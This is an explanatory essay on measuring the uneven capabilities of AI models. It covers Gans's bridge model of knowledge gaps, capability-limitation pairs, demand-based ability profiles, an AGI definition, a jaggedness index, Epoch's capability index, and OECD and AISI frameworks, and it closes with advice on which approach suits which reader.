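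A more capable model can leave its users worse off. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three types. The user learns that the first model can do only arithmetic, gives it those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. The second model seems good at all mathematics, so the user gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with the weaker model.

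### A bridge with uneven spans

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has worked out what hidden gaps of this kind mean for users. In Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, tasks lie along a line, and tasks that are close together tend to have similar answers. The AI knows the exact answer at certain points and has to estimate everything in between from the nearest known point on either side. The true answer wanders at random between those points, so the expected squared error is

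error = d × (X − d) ÷ X

where X is the length of the gap and d is the distance from one end. The error is zero at both ends and reaches X/4 in the middle. Its average over the whole gap is X/6, so long gaps are worse throughout.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose that spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. The average span is 5 metres, but someone who walks across spends only 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average span they experience is

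0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If a person considers spans of up to 6 metres safe, an engineer who reports an average span of 5 metres will make the bridge sound safer than it is for someone crossing it. A company can make the same mistake by buying an AI tool based on a benchmark that tests every area equally. Its employees will then spend most of their time in the areas where the tool is weak.

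In general, the experienced average is the ordinary average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the spans divided by their mean. Here the standard deviation is 3 metres, so CV is 0.6 and the multiplier is 1.36. If the pylons stand at random places, CV is 1, and the experienced average is twice the ordinary one.

This also shows why more knowledge doesn't make a model less uneven. Adding a pylon in the middle of every span shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. This halves both the mean and the standard deviation, so the CV and the multiplier stay the same. The person crossing is safer but still spends 80% of the way on the longer spans. METR's time horizons follow a comparable pattern, in which the 80% horizon has grown only about as fast as the 50% horizon.

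Adding pylons where the gaps are longest does reduce unevenness. The table shows the effect of adding pylons to each 10-metre stretch, always in the middle of a span.

| New pylons | Spans (metres) | Average span | Experienced average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 8 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| One, in the short span | 1, 1, 8 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| One, in the long span | 2, 4, 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Two, one in each span | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

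Putting one pylon in the long span helps almost as much as putting one in each span. But on a benchmark that weights every span equally, a developer would score just as well by putting it in the short span, where it hardly helps anyone.

### What it is worth to know where the gaps are

Someone who can see the pylons can use the good parts of a bridge that would be too risky to cross blindly. In Gans's model, the benefit of using the AI for a task is 1 − error/q, where q measures how much error the user can tolerate, and the benefit of not using it is zero. A limit of 6 metres corresponds to q = 1, because the average error on a 6-metre span is 6/6 = 1.

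| What the user knows | Share of tasks given to the AI | Average benefit per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the gaps | 100% | −0.13 |
| Which spans are short | 20% | 0.13 |
| The expected error at every point | 43% | 0.24 |

A user who knows nothing about the gaps is better off without the AI. If they can tell which spans are short, the same AI becomes useful. The last row is higher because even a long span is safe for a little over a metre at each end. Information about the gaps becomes less valuable as the AI improves, because fewer tasks are too risky.

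A model could help users foresee failures by stating its confidence accurately or declining when it is likely to be wrong, but the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were mostly poor at telling their successes from their failures. Users can also learn from experience where a model fails. Gans shows that this can be quick if their tasks are similar, but is slow if their work varies a lot. What they learn can also go out of date, because people who avoid a weak area don't find out when a new version has fixed it and so don't benefit from the improvement.

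### How well does the bridge fit real use?

The result that people mostly encounter long spans assumes that tasks arrive evenly along the bridge, but real users choose what to ask. If only 20% of their tasks fall on long spans, they experience an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, and the ordinary average of 5 makes the AI look worse than it is for them. The two averages are equal when half of the tasks fall on long spans. Users who know the weak areas will probably stay below half, while those who trust a model too widely after a few good answers, as in the study by Vafa and colleagues, may go above it.

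Gans's basic model also assumes that known points are equally dense everywhere, although he mentions uneven density as an extension. In practice, developers have good reason to train their models on what customers ask for, which puts more known points around common tasks and makes those tasks safer than the basic model suggests. The wide gaps that remain are around unusual tasks, where a user is less likely to hear about other people's bad experiences. Training doesn't follow demand perfectly, though, because people also want good judgment, which is much harder to reward than correct code.

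The most doubtful assumption is that errors come only from missing knowledge. Tsiokos added more training boards at the cutoffs, exactly where his networks were weak, but this didn't reliably remove the errors.

Finally, risk on the bridge changes gradually, so a task similar to a safe one should be nearly as safe. But the models in the study by Zhou and colleagues could fail an addition in one wording and get it right in another. Either the real gaps can be extremely narrow, or questions that look similar to a person can be very different for a model. In both cases, a user would need far more experience to find the gaps than the bridge suggests, and one success is weak evidence that the model will get the next question right.

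## Are pairs a good way to map strengths against failures?

People who see a model do one thing well or badly often draw the wrong conclusion about what else it can do. A pair makes this mistake less likely because it shows a success and a failure together. Somebody who knows that models write fluently and also invent court decisions has less reason to trust a citation just because the prose around it is good.

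A pair also records the evidence without settling whether a system "really" has a skill, as Bengio and the writing group intended.

### What a pair leaves out

Some of the original pairs, such as forecasting and novel concepts, combine claims about two different skills. Pairing these claims may suggest a trade-off that doesn't exist.

The original pairs also have no thresholds. According to one, models could not yet "effectively" control robots. GPT-6.2 Astra now succeeds in 41.2% of its attempts with a real two-armed robot, and whether that refutes the claim depends on what "effectively" means.

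A pair also doesn't show how often the failure occurs. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured hallucination rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at the highest effort setting. "Models can make things up" is true of both, and also of Gemini 4, which has a rate of 4% on a later set of questions.

Finally, there is no rule for choosing which failures to include. The six pairs left out weak performance on long tasks and in languages other than English, which the 2026 edition of the report treats as major limitations.

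### How to make a pair testable

The knowledge pair held that models know a great many facts but sometimes contradict themselves. Here is a version that somebody could test:

| Part of the claim | Testable version |
|---|---|
| System and date | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
| Task set | The 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1 |
| Conditions | No search engine; an instruction to answer only if confident; the same settings throughout |
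| Capability | The model answers 79% of the questions correctly on one attempt |
| Limitation | Of the questions it gets right in the original wording, it gets fewer than 95% right in all of four paraphrases as well |
| Result that would retire the limitation | 95% or more, with accuracy on the original wording still at least 75% |

The 79% is a published result, but the limitation is only a prediction, because the benchmark doesn't test paraphrases. If the paraphrases are as hard as the originals on average, the share that stays right could be anywhere from 39% (0.79⁴) to 100%.

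The accuracy requirement matters because a model can become consistent by answering only the few questions it knows best. That would remove the limitation only by removing much of the capability. With about 2,370 correct answers to check, a result near 95% has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so a score of 97% would be conclusive but 95.5% would not.

The more precise claim is also much narrower. It covers one model and short factual questions, and it doesn't help somebody who wants a contract summarised. Matching the scope of the original six pairs would take dozens of such claims.

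### Predicting success from what a task demands

A more ambitious approach is to predict which questions a model will get right. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in April, presents a method for doing this. Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study in which models failed at easy additions.

The method rates every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people think, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which can make a question harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten simple additions give more chances for a mistake than one but require no more mathematical skill.

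Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with a written description and three examples for every level. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample of the questions.

To measure one of a model's abilities, the researchers group the questions by the level of that ability they demand and leave out any that demand more of another ability. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

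In the 2025 preprint of their study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues show why an ability score is more stable than an average. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If a benchmark repeated the hardest of those questions many times, the model's average would fall below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each difficulty level would not change.

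The profiles also help explain why a model can do well on one "reasoning" test and badly on another. A small DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative, 4.3 in logical and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. The table shows its results on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What a typical question demands | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Little reasoning (levels 2, 1 and 0) | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | More reasoning than GPQA | 61.8% |
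| GPQA | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | A great deal of reasoning (around level 4, sometimes 5) | 13.3% |

Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the model can reason, and someone who saw only the last might conclude that it can't. The profile improves on a pair, which would record both results, by explaining them.

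The ratings also show that a benchmark's name can be a poor guide to what it tests. Zhou and colleagues consider a benchmark sound if its questions vary widely in how much they require of the ability it is meant to test and require little of any other. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. For example, the Civil Service Examination benchmark is meant to test logic, but its questions varied more in how much applied and social science they required. A testable pair can have the same problem if its author picks the task set by name.

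To make the predictions, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each model. Each classifier uses the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

| Questions to predict | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

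A model's average score has a discrimination of only 0.50 because it doesn't separate likely successes from likely failures. Even on entirely new benchmarks, the classifier matched the best of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues asked to judge their own success. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differed, but the classifier has the advantage of predicting the outcome before the model starts work.

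Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's discrimination score of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of individual predictions were right.

The *Nature* study used only text questions, and its 15 models, which include OpenAI's o1 and small versions of DeepSeek-R1, are far behind today's best. Few of the questions are at level 5 or above, so the battery would need harder ones to find the limits of today's best models. An ability score is the difficulty level at which a model fails half the time. Anyone who needs 99% success has to stay well below that level, and how far below depends on how sharply the model's success rate falls as difficulty rises.

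### Defining AGI by a profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence using a profile of ten broad abilities. A system counts as AGI if it matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on more than a century of test results, and each has a weight of 10%.

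| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The row for storing memories is the most useful. Neither model could learn anything lasting from experience, a weakness missing from all the 2024 pairs. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide such gaps with "capability contortions". For example, a very long prompt can substitute for memory, but this gets expensive and fails when the work depends on weeks of experience.

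The total is less useful. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by having no long-term memory, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for the same reason and adds that the framework tests each system only once. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the ordinary average because it lets strengths make up for a missing ability. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

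The choice of abilities is also open to dispute. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed because they consider these human concepts uninformative about AI. Dropping those two and weighting the other eight equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 62.5% but hardly change GPT-4's.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for fixing its ten areas in advance, so that a system can't pass by excelling at a favourable selection of them. But it says the definition leaves open the important question of whether a system has an ability that it shows only when prompted. This matters for cases like the car wash question, where the right prompt made most of the difference.

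### Putting a number on jaggedness

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure how uneven a model is compared with people. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations the model's score x lies above or below the human average μ:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the human scores. They cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman skill doesn't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these capped values over all N tasks:

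J = √( Σ(z − average z)² ÷ N )

Their example uses two tasks, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less uneven, because it improved most where it was weak. J fell by about 0.6.

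J can be zero for a model that is equally bad at everything, so it should be reported with the average. J also depends on whose performance sets the baseline. In the example, the mathematics baseline comes from experts and the puzzle baseline from people in general. If ordinary adults had taken the mathematics test, both models would probably have reached the cap of 3, and J would have been about 2.0 for the first and 1.3 for the second.

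The cap will cause more trouble as models improve. A model that is 3 standard deviations above people at one task and 30 above them at another gets a J of zero, although its abilities are extremely uneven. Morris and colleagues admit that the cap is somewhat arbitrary. They present the two-task example as an illustration, not a measurement of Gemini.

### One system's profile: GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Epoch AI's index rated GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, and Claude Fable 5.1 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. This difference between developers is probably more than chance, because most generations of Anthropic's models have been relatively strong in software, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026).

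The index estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, so that these values predict the model's scores as closely as possible:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

For mathematics, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimates C from the mathematics scores alone, as its *Domain-specific ECI* explains. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

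Astra's score of 170 therefore means it does as well in mathematics as Epoch would expect from a model with an overall index of 170. The score doesn't mean Astra is better at mathematics than at programming in any absolute sense, because the index only compares models with one another. The index also can't show which field is advancing faster, because Epoch scales every field to rise at the same overall pace.

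How much a six-point difference in capability changes the expected score depends on the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 165. If its slope is 0.1, increasing capability from 164 to 170 raises the expected score from 48% to 62%. If its slope is 0.3, the same increase raises the score from 43% to 82%.

Small differences in the index mean little. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro's overall index, for example, runs from 159.0 to 164.9, so Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 is weak evidence that Astra is better. An index for one field can be based on as few as two benchmarks. Epoch also changed its method in November, so the September figures shouldn't be compared with later ones.

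There is still a good argument for using a single number. Epoch AI found that models rank in much the same order on most benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. Part of this correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, which differ on almost everything.

But none of Astra's three numbers measures whether it would solve the same problem twice, how much harm its mistakes do, or whether it would notice them. A reader couldn't predict from an index of 166 that Astra would make a mistake like the token budget it set in Epoch's test of staff work.

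### Levels and lists for governments

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published as a beta version, rate AI systems of the GPT-4o period on nine scales, from language to robotic intelligence, with five levels each. The most advanced language models were at about level 3 in language, which means they reliably interpret and produce correct meanings. Level 5 requires humour, critical thinking in real-life situations and the ability to learn any language from a small amount of data.

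A level combines so many things that very different systems can share one. In social interaction, GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO were both at level 2. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity. AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems. Describing each system with a capability-limitation pair would have been more informative than giving both the same level.

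On the creativity scale, the OECD's experts put current systems at level 3 because their output can be surprising, but they also list producing surprising output among the remaining challenges. Both can be true if models surprise people only occasionally. A single level can't show that, which is the problem the pairs were designed to handle.

The UK's AI Security Institute took a different approach and asked experts what still prevents AI from automating most intellectual work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* reports eight limitations and describes these six, with evidence that would indicate progress:

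| Limitation | Evidence of progress |
|---|---|
| Tasks with results that are hard to check | Wins in competitions with human judges, such as essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons, including outside software |
| Complex environments | Better results in field tests, such as running a vending machine, where Claude failed to make a profit |
| Reliability | Better scores on tests of long reasoning and hallucination |
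| Learning on the job | Better use of background information; models that adapt their own weights in real applications |
| Original insight | More AI hypotheses that prove correct; AI-written papers in leading journals |

The right-hand column adds what the 2024 pairs lacked, but it has few thresholds. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, for example, are clearly progress towards original insight, but the list doesn't specify how much progress would be enough. AISI also interviewed mainly experts who think larger language models could lead to AGI, so it may have missed obstacles that sceptics would name.

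Parts of the list are already out of date. AISI extrapolated from METR's earlier estimate that time horizons double every seven months to reach month-long tasks by 2030. The more recent estimate is a doubling every 131 days, which would make that date considerably earlier.

### Which map suits which reader?

Policymakers write rules that last for years and can't rerun a benchmark before each decision. A short list of testable pairs suits them best, because each pair has a date and a result that would show it no longer holds. AISI's list is the closest existing example and mainly lacks thresholds. The OECD's levels are easier to explain and cover robots, but they are too broad to show which weakness a rule should address. Morris and colleagues suggest that policymakers might prefer profiles based on how people use AI, but acknowledge that these would lag behind events, which is a serious drawback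 for anyone trying to prepare.

**A buyer** who wants to know whether a model can do a particular company's work can use Epoch's indices by field to help narrow the choice to a few models. The buyer should then run each one several times on a sample of the company's own tasks, because none of these maps includes the time needed to check the work or the damage a missed mistake could do. A company with thousands of varied text tasks could also use the *Nature* method to decide which ones to give to a model, as Zhou and colleagues propose, but it would first have to train the classifier on a current model.

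**An evaluator** gets the most from the *Nature* profiles, because they give predictions that can be proved wrong. The evaluator should run each question several times to see whether a predicted 80% success rate means that the model fails the same questions every time or that its failures vary randomly between runs. The ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues help check for gaps that ordinary benchmarks miss, such as long-term memory. The jaggedness index is worth calculating only for successive models on the same tasks, with the same human baseline and the same cap.
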